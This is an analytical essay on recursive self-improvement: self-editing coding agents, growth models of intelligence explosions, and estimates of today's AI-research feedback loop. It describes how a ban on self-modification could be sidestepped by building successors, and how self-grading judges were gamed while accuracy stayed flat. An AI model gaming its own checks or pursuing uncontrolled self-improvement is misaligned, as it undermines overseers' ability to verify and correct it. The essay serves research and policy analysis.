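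*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a later essay, similarly describes a "systemic process" in which specialised tools automate routine research tasks and make new tasks manageable. Some of Drexler's expectations have proved less accurate. He thought self-transforming agents, by which he meant generally intelligent ones, would be harder to build than automated research, but researchers have since found it quite easy to build simple agents that rewrite their own harnesses. General-purpose language models can also do many of the jobs he expected to be divided among specialised systems, which makes it harder to offer a capable product that isn't useful for AI research.

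### Where does ordinary learning end?

If any change to a system's weights counts as self-modification, a spam filter that adapts to new junk mail modifies itself every day. A narrower criterion, close to the test for recursion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, counts only changes to the learning procedure.

This works well for game-playing programs. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues trained a neural network to superhuman strength at Go and chess by having it play against itself. The learning algorithm, which people had designed, did not change during training. The network became far better at the games without improving at designing learning algorithms.

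Continual learning, in which a system keeps training after release, is harder to classify. Suppose a language model updates its weights on whatever it reads, always by the same rule. If it reads mostly about cooking, this is ordinary learning, but if it reads machine-learning papers and the logs of its own training, it may become a better AI researcher. It could then write a better training program for its successor, even though its own learning rule had never changed. The criterion misses this because it applies only to the rule, not to what the system has learned.

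Learned optimisers cause the opposite problem, because the same update can count as learning at one level and as a change to the learning procedure at another. An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. Engineers usually write this rule by hand, but they can also train a second network to do it. Adjusting the second network's weights is ordinary learning for that network, but it changes how the first network learns. In 2021, Luke Metz and colleagues used a learned optimiser to help train itself, though a fixed procedure still ran the process from outside by training many copies and building on the best ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) adds another layer, with an AI agent that evolves learnable optimisers from scratch.

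The criterion also includes trivial changes. A program that halves the size of its weight updates every thousand steps has altered its learning procedure, but nobody would call this the start of an explosion. A more useful test is whether a change to any part of the system makes the next improvement arrive sooner, require fewer resources or go further. Researchers have to measure this because they can't infer it from which part changed. By this test, keeping the learning rule fixed would not be enough to prevent self-improvement, because the system can still learn AI research.

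### Programs that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own harness. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with testing. They started with a deliberately simple agent, built around a fixed language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

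1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes this feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents then try a larger set.
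5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or about eight hours for each new agent with two in progress at a time.

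The system's discoveries were mostly sensible engineering. It learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, and to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best. Since the first agent was basic, much of the gain probably came from catching up with what human engineers already did. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent on SWE-bench but fell short of the best commercial ones. Its new harness also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

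Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing. Its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving, which suggests that the self-editing helped. They leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. Throughout, they did not change the language model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

They also kept one step of the editing process fixed, the step that turns test results into an instruction about what to change. This worked because solving programming tasks and editing one's own program take much the same skills. An agent that wrote better poems would not become any better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore made the editing procedure part of the program that the agent can edit. They tried this on two tasks outside ordinary coding.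 One was to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, the scoring rule from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The median scores over five runs were:

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
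| Hyperagents with a fixed editing procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents with an editable procedure | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first score for paper review is misleading, because the initial agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. The difference between the editable version and the hand-customised one was not statistically significant. A safe reading is that the system did on its own roughly what engineers could do by customising the earlier one.

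The next experiment is more relevant to an intelligence explosion. The researchers took editing procedures that had evolved on those two tasks and applied them to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They held each procedure fixed for 50 rounds and measured how much it improved the agents it worked on. The initial procedure had a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones produced substantial gains. In a further check, the researchers traced nearly all of the benefit to the editing procedure rather than to skills the agents had brought with them. This is good evidence that a system became better at improving agents. But the language models, tasks and scoring stayed fixed, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

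Other researchers have changed different parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Some designs deliberately limit the recursion. Recuris, from *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, can change how it manages its memory, but its language model and improvement procedure stay fixed.

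### Models that train on their own output

In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model writes its own training examples and updates its weights on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the examples that lead to better results, so the model also gets better at writing its own updates. This is more than ordinary learning by the criterion above, although the reinforcement-learning procedure stays fixed.

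*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) reverses the design of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The harness, including its tools and memory, stays fixed while the language model changes from one generation to the next. Each generation is meant to produce work that a stronger outside model judges better than the work of earlier generations.

An outside judge is useful because a model that marks its own work can learn to pass its own checks without getting better at the task. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while its accuracy against a hidden answer key did not change. Judges from other model families accepted the same mistakes, so an outside judge is not always enough. In a robotics study the paper also cites, changes to the robot's skills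 kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

### How often do researchers test the improver?

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for every paper up to October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in its title or abstract. Of the 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop, 90 called their own system recursively self-improving. Only 60 per cent of those 90 tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose between versions, and only 22 per cent checked the results of two or more complete reruns.

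Both checks matter because a loop can appear to improve by luck. Suppose an agent proposes 99 useless changes and keeps any change that raises its score on a noisy test. On average, it will keep about four. If the random error in each score is typically 3 percentage points, the agent will appear to gain about 7.5 points without getting any better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain is probably too large for luck to explain, and its score also rose on many Polyglot tasks it had not seen during the search.

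Showing that the improver itself got better is harder, because the system it works on changes at the same time. For example, an early improver might add 10 points to a weak system and a later one 80 points to a different system. The later improver may not be better, because any improver might have added 80 points to the second system. A fair test gives both improvers the same starting system and budget. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only 4 did this.

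An AI assistant did the first round of classification for this audit and agreed with the final human decisions on only 81 per cent of a checked sample. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although a separate coder went through the comparisons of improvers. An improver that wasn't tested may also have improved. But most of the published evidence shows only that these loops produce better agents, which a loop with a fixed improver can do too.

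### Is there an introspection threshold?

In the preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest that sustained self-improvement may require introspection, an ability that current models lack. By introspection they mean that a system can simulate its own operations and judge possible changes to them. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. They propose a similar threshold for language models, which a system would need introspection to cross.

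The formal argument uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain a full description of its own code and compute with it. The paper uses this result to construct a program that simulates itself, and proves that the program could modify any part of itself. It also proves that improvement is undecidable in general, so no procedure can correctly judge every possible change. A system can still find many good changes by trying them out, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

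The evidence about current models is less decisive. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that language models have only "quasi-introspection", since they can monitor some of their own reasoning but lack full access to the weights and mechanisms behind it. They note that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often make their reasoning worse by revising it. But poor feedback could explain these results just as well as a lack of introspection. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also say that model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety, could hold back even a system with perfect knowledge of itself.

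Even if the threshold exists, it probably wouldn't prevent an AI from building a successor. The AI would need the training code, the data and the test results, which are ordinary files. Human engineers build language models without being able to simulate their own brains.

### What would a ban on self-modification leave open?

Suppose a law forbade every AI system to change its own code, weights, architecture or learning procedure. It would stop SEAL, along with many harmless programs such as the spam filter. But a developer could still ask a fixed model to write training code, generate data and run experiments for a new model, which could do the same for its successor. No system would have modified itself, but this is the process in Good's main argument. It also worries developers, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) discusses full recursive self-improvement in terms of systems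 that could build their own successors.

Training a new model takes months, while rewriting a harness takes hours. The ban on self-modification would not necessarily restrict the loop to the slower method, because two agents could rewrite each other's harnesses without either modifying itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine already comes close to this. It keeps each parent unchanged in its archive and treats the edited copy as a new agent, so one could reasonably argue that it only builds successors, even though it is the best-known self-modifying program.

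A rule meant to slow the loop would therefore have to cover work to improve any AI system. Such a rule would be much harder to write, because most of that work is ordinary programming and experiment.

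## What makes improvement speed up, and what makes it fade?

Chalmers's series counts generations and has no clock. To add one, economists let a system's rate of improvement depend on how capable it already is. The simplest equation of this kind is

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r is the elasticity of that rate with respect to capability. If r is 2, for example, a system that becomes twice as capable improves four times as fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) starts from this equation and asks which of its results still hold in a more realistic model.

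### Growth with a single exponent

If A starts at 1, the solution for any r other than 1 is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r) × k × t]^(1/(1 − r))

and there are three cases:

- If r is below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential. With r at 0 it rises in a straight line, and with r at ½ it rises as the square of time. It never stops rising, but the percentage gain each year keeps shrinking.
- If r is exactly 1, the formula above breaks down and the solution is the exponential e^(kt), with the same percentage gain every year.
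- If r is above 1, the term in square brackets falls to zero at time 1/((r − 1) × k), and A passes every finite level before then. This is singular growth.

The three columns of the recalcitrance table earlier, for Bostrom's model, had exponents of 0, 1 and 2.

Doubling times make the difference easier to see. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the rest go as follows:

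| r | Length of the second doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 45 years | 150 years | never |
| 0.8 | 2.3 years | 7 years | 40 years | never |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.2 | 1.7 years | 7 months | 11.6 years | 15.4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 32 days | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
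| 2 | 1 year | 34 hours | 4.0 years | 4 years |

Exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 lead to very different futures, but their second doublings differ by only about seven months, so the two would be hard to tell apart using a few years of noisy data.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The equation must stop describing the world by the date in the last column, but it can be accurate until shortly before then. He cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an r of about 2. That pattern eventually broke down, as the population forecasts that Thorstad cites show.

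### Researchers, duplicated work and harder ideas

So far r is just a number. The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that helps to explain where it comes from:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast, because many of them work on the same things or spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents Thorstad's fishing problem. If β is 0.5, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once technology is four times as advanced.

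With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress fades. To keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate, a society has to keep adding researchers. In Jones's account, a growing population supplied them, and better technology helped the population grow.

AI could supply them much more directly. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

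dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This has the same form as the first equation, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from each gain in efficiency more than makes up for new ideas getting harder to find.

When efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce. With λ at 0.6, this alone would speed up research by 52 per cent. But the remaining ideas are harder, which divides the rate by 1.32 when β is 0.4. Software therefore improves 15 per cent faster in percentage terms after each doubling, as in the row for 1.2 above. If the two values are swapped, it improves 13 per cent more slowly each time, as in the row for 0.8. Buying more chips raises C, which speeds up improvement at every level of A but doesn't change the exponent.

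Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The next section compares published estimates, which usually give the ratio λ/β. This ratio is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is above 1, and both quantities are written as r.

Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion. The AI researchers become cheaper to run, so there are more of them, but they don't become cleverer. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more effective. That seems reasonable if the model's other assumptions hold. But the model also assumes that no human labour is needed anywhere and that research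 requires only more labour, and both assumptions make an explosion look easier.

### Solomonoff's doublings

The idea of putting AI labour into such equations is older than the economics papers. Ray Solomonoff, who spent most of his career on the theory of machine learning, used it in 1985. In Ord's simplified retelling, artificial researchers take over the work of making computers faster. Because they run on those computers, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. If the first takes two years, the total is

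2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

This matches the bottom row of the table.

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) assumes that the cost of computing normally halves every four years, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. A fixed yearly budget buys artificial scientists, and buys more of them as prices fall. Once they match the human community, costs halve in two years instead of four. The equations reach infinity for any budget above zero, and the budget determines only the date. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, they reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years.

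Solomonoff wrote that an infinity like this one usually means the equations have stopped being valid. The weak point, he wrote, was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past declines had needed a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits. He settled on a growth factor of at least 100 in about 11 years. To convey this, he asked readers to imagine the previous hundred years of science and technology, from relativity to lasers, arriving in a single year.

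In Jones's terms, the simplified example sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. This is the most favourable case. If β were 0.5, the same series would take 6.8 years instead of 4. If β were 1, every doubling would take two years. The work on semiconductor research that Thorstad cites suggests that β is well above 0 for chips, so the four-year figure illustrates how the loop works but is a poor guide to its speed.

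### What happens when improvement comes in cycles?

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. But real AI development goes in cycles, because a better training method doesn't help researchers until someone has trained a model with it. Ord's main contribution is to show how much this matters. He calls the length of one cycle the generation time.

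Suppose that every cycle takes one year and that a system gains the square of its current capability each time. In the continuous equation this is r = 2, and capability reaches infinity in a finite time. In yearly steps, a system that starts at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite in any given year, because there have been finitely many steps and each added a finite amount. The same holds for any rule of improvement, however large the gains, as long as the generation time stays fixed.

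Singular growth therefore needs infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens if and only if two conditions both hold:

1. The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.
2. The gains, added together, have no upper limit.

The first condition is stricter than it sounds. If the second cycle takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the cycle time goes to zero, but the total time is still infinite. If the second takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on, the total is only about 1.6 times the length of the first cycle. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found much the same threshold for successive generations of faster machines.

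The second condition is surprisingly easy to meet, because capability need only rise by the same amount in each cycle, or even by amounts that shrink slowly. But both conditions must be met. Even if a system improves enormously in every cycle, its capability will not reach infinity if the cycles shorten too slowly. Small improvements that meet the second condition are sufficient if the cycles shorten fast enough.

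Singular growth is impossible if each generation of improvement takes some minimum time, and Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. The fastest loops, such as rewriting a harness, improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Others are very slow. For example, replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Research might greatly shorten any of these loops, but probably not to zero.

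Suppose that Solomonoff's series has a floor, so that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years, and after that there are four a year. At year four, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and at year six they are 8,192 times as fast. With a floor of one year, they would be only 32 times as fast at year six. Any floor prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, but the height of the floor matters much more to people living through the growth because it determines how fast computers improve.

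In Ord's sketch of what might follow, progress starts at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time and growth speeds up. When generation times can fall no further, growth becomes a very fast exponential, and it eventually levels off as the system runs out of room to improve. The exponential phase depends on his assumption that each cycle improves the system by the same percentage. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear instead.

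Ord's result is a theorem, so the only question is how widely it applies. It rules out a conclusion that few people believed literally, but it leaves most of the practical worry in place, as Ord himself says. If AI made research a constant ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Such growth need not be faster than exponential, but it would leave much less time for safety research and for society to react.

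### Can anyone see it coming?

In the simple power-law equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular, so rising growth rates would imply that the system reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this holds only because of the form of that equation. A system that grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after would be growing faster than any exponential, but it would stay finite at every date if the pattern continued. Even without cycles, some rules produce this kind of growth, including a rate of improvement proportional to A times the logarithm of A, but they form a narrow class among continuous equations. Once cycles have a minimum length, all growth faster than exponential is non-singular.

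Measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop, and a slow stretch now could precede a fast one later. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times could fall.

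A different problem is that the same progress can be exponential on one scale and a straight line on another, as with chess ratings, so "faster than exponential" has no fixed meaning until people agree on how to measure intelligence. Singular growth is more robust, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. A system that stops making mistakes at some kind of task has an infinite average time between failures, even if its success rate has only risen from 99 to 100 per cent.

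### Does the need to retrain slow the loop?

The most obvious long cycle is training a leading model from scratch, which took about three months in early 2025. If each generation of AI researchers takes that long to train, the loop may not be able to speed up at all. The research organisation Forethought examined this objection in a rough note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

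The note's answer is that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Developers use those five doublings to train more capable models, as they would have done anyway. They then need a sixth to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, and so in half the time. The pace of progress now doubles after every six efficiency doublings instead of every five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer but still occurs. In a more extreme case, where one doubling would have been enough, developers need two, so retraining slows the fastest scenarios most.

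The note also describes a small simulation in which full automation of AI research arrives while training still takes 100 days. Software efficiency reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. The delay is much more than 20 per cent because nobody has shortened training runs in advance. With initial runs of 30 days, retraining only doubles the time. Forethought concludes that the whole process is unlikely to take less than ten months, unless training runs have already become shorter or developers can make large gains without training, for example from better prompting and tools.

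The reply is persuasive for the early stages. It depends on splitting a training run across more and more chips without losing too much efficiency. If that fails, retraining could slow the loop much more, according to the note. The reply also assumes no minimum training time. If there is one, even a day, Ord's theorem applies and the infinity disappears, though a loop that produced a better model every day would still be worrying. Retraining is therefore better understood as delaying improvement than as making it fade.

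### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists ask how many new infections each infection causes. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks a similar question about gains in capability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number as

(potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ hardening

The potential gain is how much a small rise in capability increases later research productivity. Only a share of that gain reaches the next system, because some AI-written work fails its tests, waits for a human reviewer or never makes it into a trained model. The realised gain is the potential gain multiplied by this share. Hardening is the rate at which further progress gets harder as capability rises.

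Suppose the potential gain is 3, half of it gets through, and the hardening is 2. A rise of 0.01 in capability then increases research productivity by about 1.5 per cent through the loop, while the harder problems ahead reduce it by about 2 per cent. The reproduction number is 0.75, so the effect fades over successive cycles. If all of the gain got through, the number would be 1.5, so the effect would grow.

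Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. On this scale, the Jones model with AI labour has a realised gain of λ and a hardening of β, so the reproduction number is λ/β. Burtsev adds that this number can change as a system improves, and that it depends on how well an organisation turns AI-written research into better models. A laboratory with excellent AI researchers could remain below the threshold if its review process is slow.

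More money or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't show that the loop is sustaining itself. A system can also cross the threshold before anyone notices, because the effect of a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research is going on. With a reproduction number of 1.06 and a six-month cycle, that effect grows by at most 6 per cent every half-year, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary progress.

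### Four scenarios and a finite runway

To show how the number might change, Burtsev places today's capability at 0 and the limit of the current approach to AI at 1. He puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, at 0.5, and a much stronger artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Hardening starts at 2 and rises without limit as capability approaches 1. The share of gains that gets through starts at one half and rises towards the whole. A gain takes six months to go round the loop. Without any feedback from AI, AGI arrives after 24 years, a date chosen to fit surveys of experts. Only the potential gain differs between the scenarios:

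| Potential gain | Reproduction number at the start | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the loop never sustains itself, but AI's help still makes ASI arrive about 22 years earlier. In the third row, the reproduction number is above 1 only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the capability scale. It falls below 1 long before AGI, but the lead gained in that period remains. In the last row, AGI and ASI arrive less than six months apart, both while gains are still multiplying.

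In the last three rows, the number is above 1 for a time and then falls below it, because Burtsev assumes a fixed limit and makes progress infinitely hard near it. The fading is therefore an assumption of the model, not a finding. He calls the distance to the limit a runway and adds that a new scientific idea could extend it and restart the process. Nobody has measured the potential gain, the hardening or the share that gets through, and he presents the dates as illustrations. The table does show how sensitive the result is to the potential gain, since the gap between AGI and ASI ranges from 72 years to less than half a year.

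### Can several slow loops make a fast one?

Laboratories learn from each other's papers, software and former staff, so improvement can speed up across a group of laboratories even if it would fade in each one alone. Suppose there are two, and a gain worth 1 at either leads to a further gain of 0.6 in the same laboratory and 0.5 in the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold, so a gain of 1 would lead to gains of 0.6 in the first cycle, 0.36 in the second and 0.22 in the third. With both laboratories learning from each other, their combined gains would be 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33.

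Burtsev proves this for any number of actors, in a version of the model without delays. Each actor's effects on itself and on the others can be written as a grid of numbers. Gains grow across the whole network if the grid's spectral radius, the factor by which each pass through the grid eventually multiplies a gain, is above 1. This can happen even if every actor alone is below the threshold.

He illustrates it with three more scenarios. Closed laboratories that share little reach AGI in 10.4 years and ASI 6.1 years later. An open group, in which every member is below the threshold but all share freely, reaches AGI in 9.8 years and ASI 2.8 years later, despite 20 per cent less research effort than the closed laboratories. Rival blocs with 20 per cent more effort reach AGI first, in 9.0 years, but need another 4.5 to reach ASI. The scenarios also differ in how long gains take to spread, so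 we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from openness. The mathematical point doesn't depend on the scenarios, and it means that an inspector who measured each company's loop separately could find every one below the threshold and still miss self-sustaining acceleration in the industry as a whole.

### More tasks or cheaper work?

The Jones model counts research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a good one.

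Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, a much narrower measure than general capability. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can already do. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. The tasks complement each other, so doing one extremely well doesn't make up for neglecting another.

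If only efficiency improves, human work becomes the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Even with unlimited AI labour, human researchers can at best concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, and this limits the overall pace. AI has to take on more of the research tasks to raise that limit.

If only capability improves, computing power becomes the bottleneck. An AI workforce equivalent to 1,000 human researchers can take on more and more kinds of task, but it is still equivalent to 1,000 researchers. Meanwhile, new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress fades.

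Self-sustaining acceleration needs both, and the conditions are

λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

As before, λ and β stand for duplicated effort and harder ideas. When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent. The parameter σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can substitute for work on another. The first condition is close to the Jones result and reproduces it if η is 1. The second condition is new. If λ, β and σ are all 0.5, efficiency has to grow faster than the technology level, but the human share of tasks has to shrink only a little more than half as fast as technology improves. The slower of the two kinds of progress determines the eventual pace, and Tadepalli's estimates, though uncertain, suggest that efficiency is more likely to be the slower one.

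The separation improves on a single pool of labour, but it makes efficiency a very broad category. If an AI system writes better code for the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, even though most people would call the system more capable. A system with far better judgement than any human about which experiments to run also counts only as more efficient. Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, since some share of tasks always remains human, and it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck. Its equations are also continuous, so they allow singular growth, which Ord's argument about cycles would rule out if there is a minimum generation time.

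The model is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants capable systems without runaway self-improvement. AI could take on more and more research tasks without setting off self-sustaining acceleration, as long as the work did not also get cheaper too quickly. But customers pay for cheaper and better work, and a method that halves the cost of answering their questions will often halve the cost of running an AI researcher too.

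## How strong is the loop now?

AI can speed up AI research without speeding it up enough to keep the acceleration going. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to tell whether the current speedup is large enough. The paper, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, writes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three elasticities and puts rough numbers into it.

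### Once round the loop

The elasticities are:

- *The return to research*: the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Efficiency doubles when a model of the same capability takes half as much computing power to train. In the Jones model, this return is λ/β.
- *The research response*: the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable, with the same people and chips.
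- *The capability response*: the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

The product works like Burtsev's reproduction number: above 1, acceleration sustains itself, and below 1, the effect of each gain fades.

In the version of the Jones model where AI does all the research, the research and capability responses multiply to 1, so only the return to research matters. Cunningham and colleagues' condition also covers the period when people still do much of the work, so we can use it to learn something about the present.

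### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from models' results on many benchmarks. They had usable data for two of the three elasticities.

They set the return to research at 1. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady percentage rates, the extra effort just makes up for ideas getting harder to find, so the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Earlier work suggests that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have both been growing at about that rate, so the ratio is about 1.

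The estimate of the capability response comes from how index scores rise with the computing power used in training. A 1 per cent increase in computing power goes with a rise of about 0.065 points, and a doubling with about 4.5 points. The estimate assumes that a given percentage improvement in algorithms raises scores as much as the same percentage increase in chips.

They have almost no direct evidence on the research response, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, research effort rises by about 1 per cent, which is enough to produce another 1 per cent of efficiency. The threshold is therefore about 15 per cent a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made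 its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of only about 0.6 per cent, so each gain is smaller than the last.

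### How much weight can the 9 per cent bear?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. METR's survey of technical workers found reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point over 16 points. The staff survey also appeared in the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so 16 points may not be the right distance. The gain in the work people do is also larger than the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

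But the loop could be stronger now than the 9 per cent average implies, because the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. If productivity rose to 1.4 times its starting level over the first ten points and to four times that level over the last six, the average would be the same, but each of the last six points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the research response is rising, and say that their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

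They also suggest a second way to estimate the research response. Older work on the trade-off between better models and more copies implies that one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The effect on all research is this figure multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. For one index point to raise all research by 15 per cent, that share would have to be about half at the higher figure and the whole budget at the lower one. Even a 9 per cent rise would need a share of between 30 and 60 per cent. The laboratories have not published the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments. If so, either the survey figure is too high or the older work undervalues better models.

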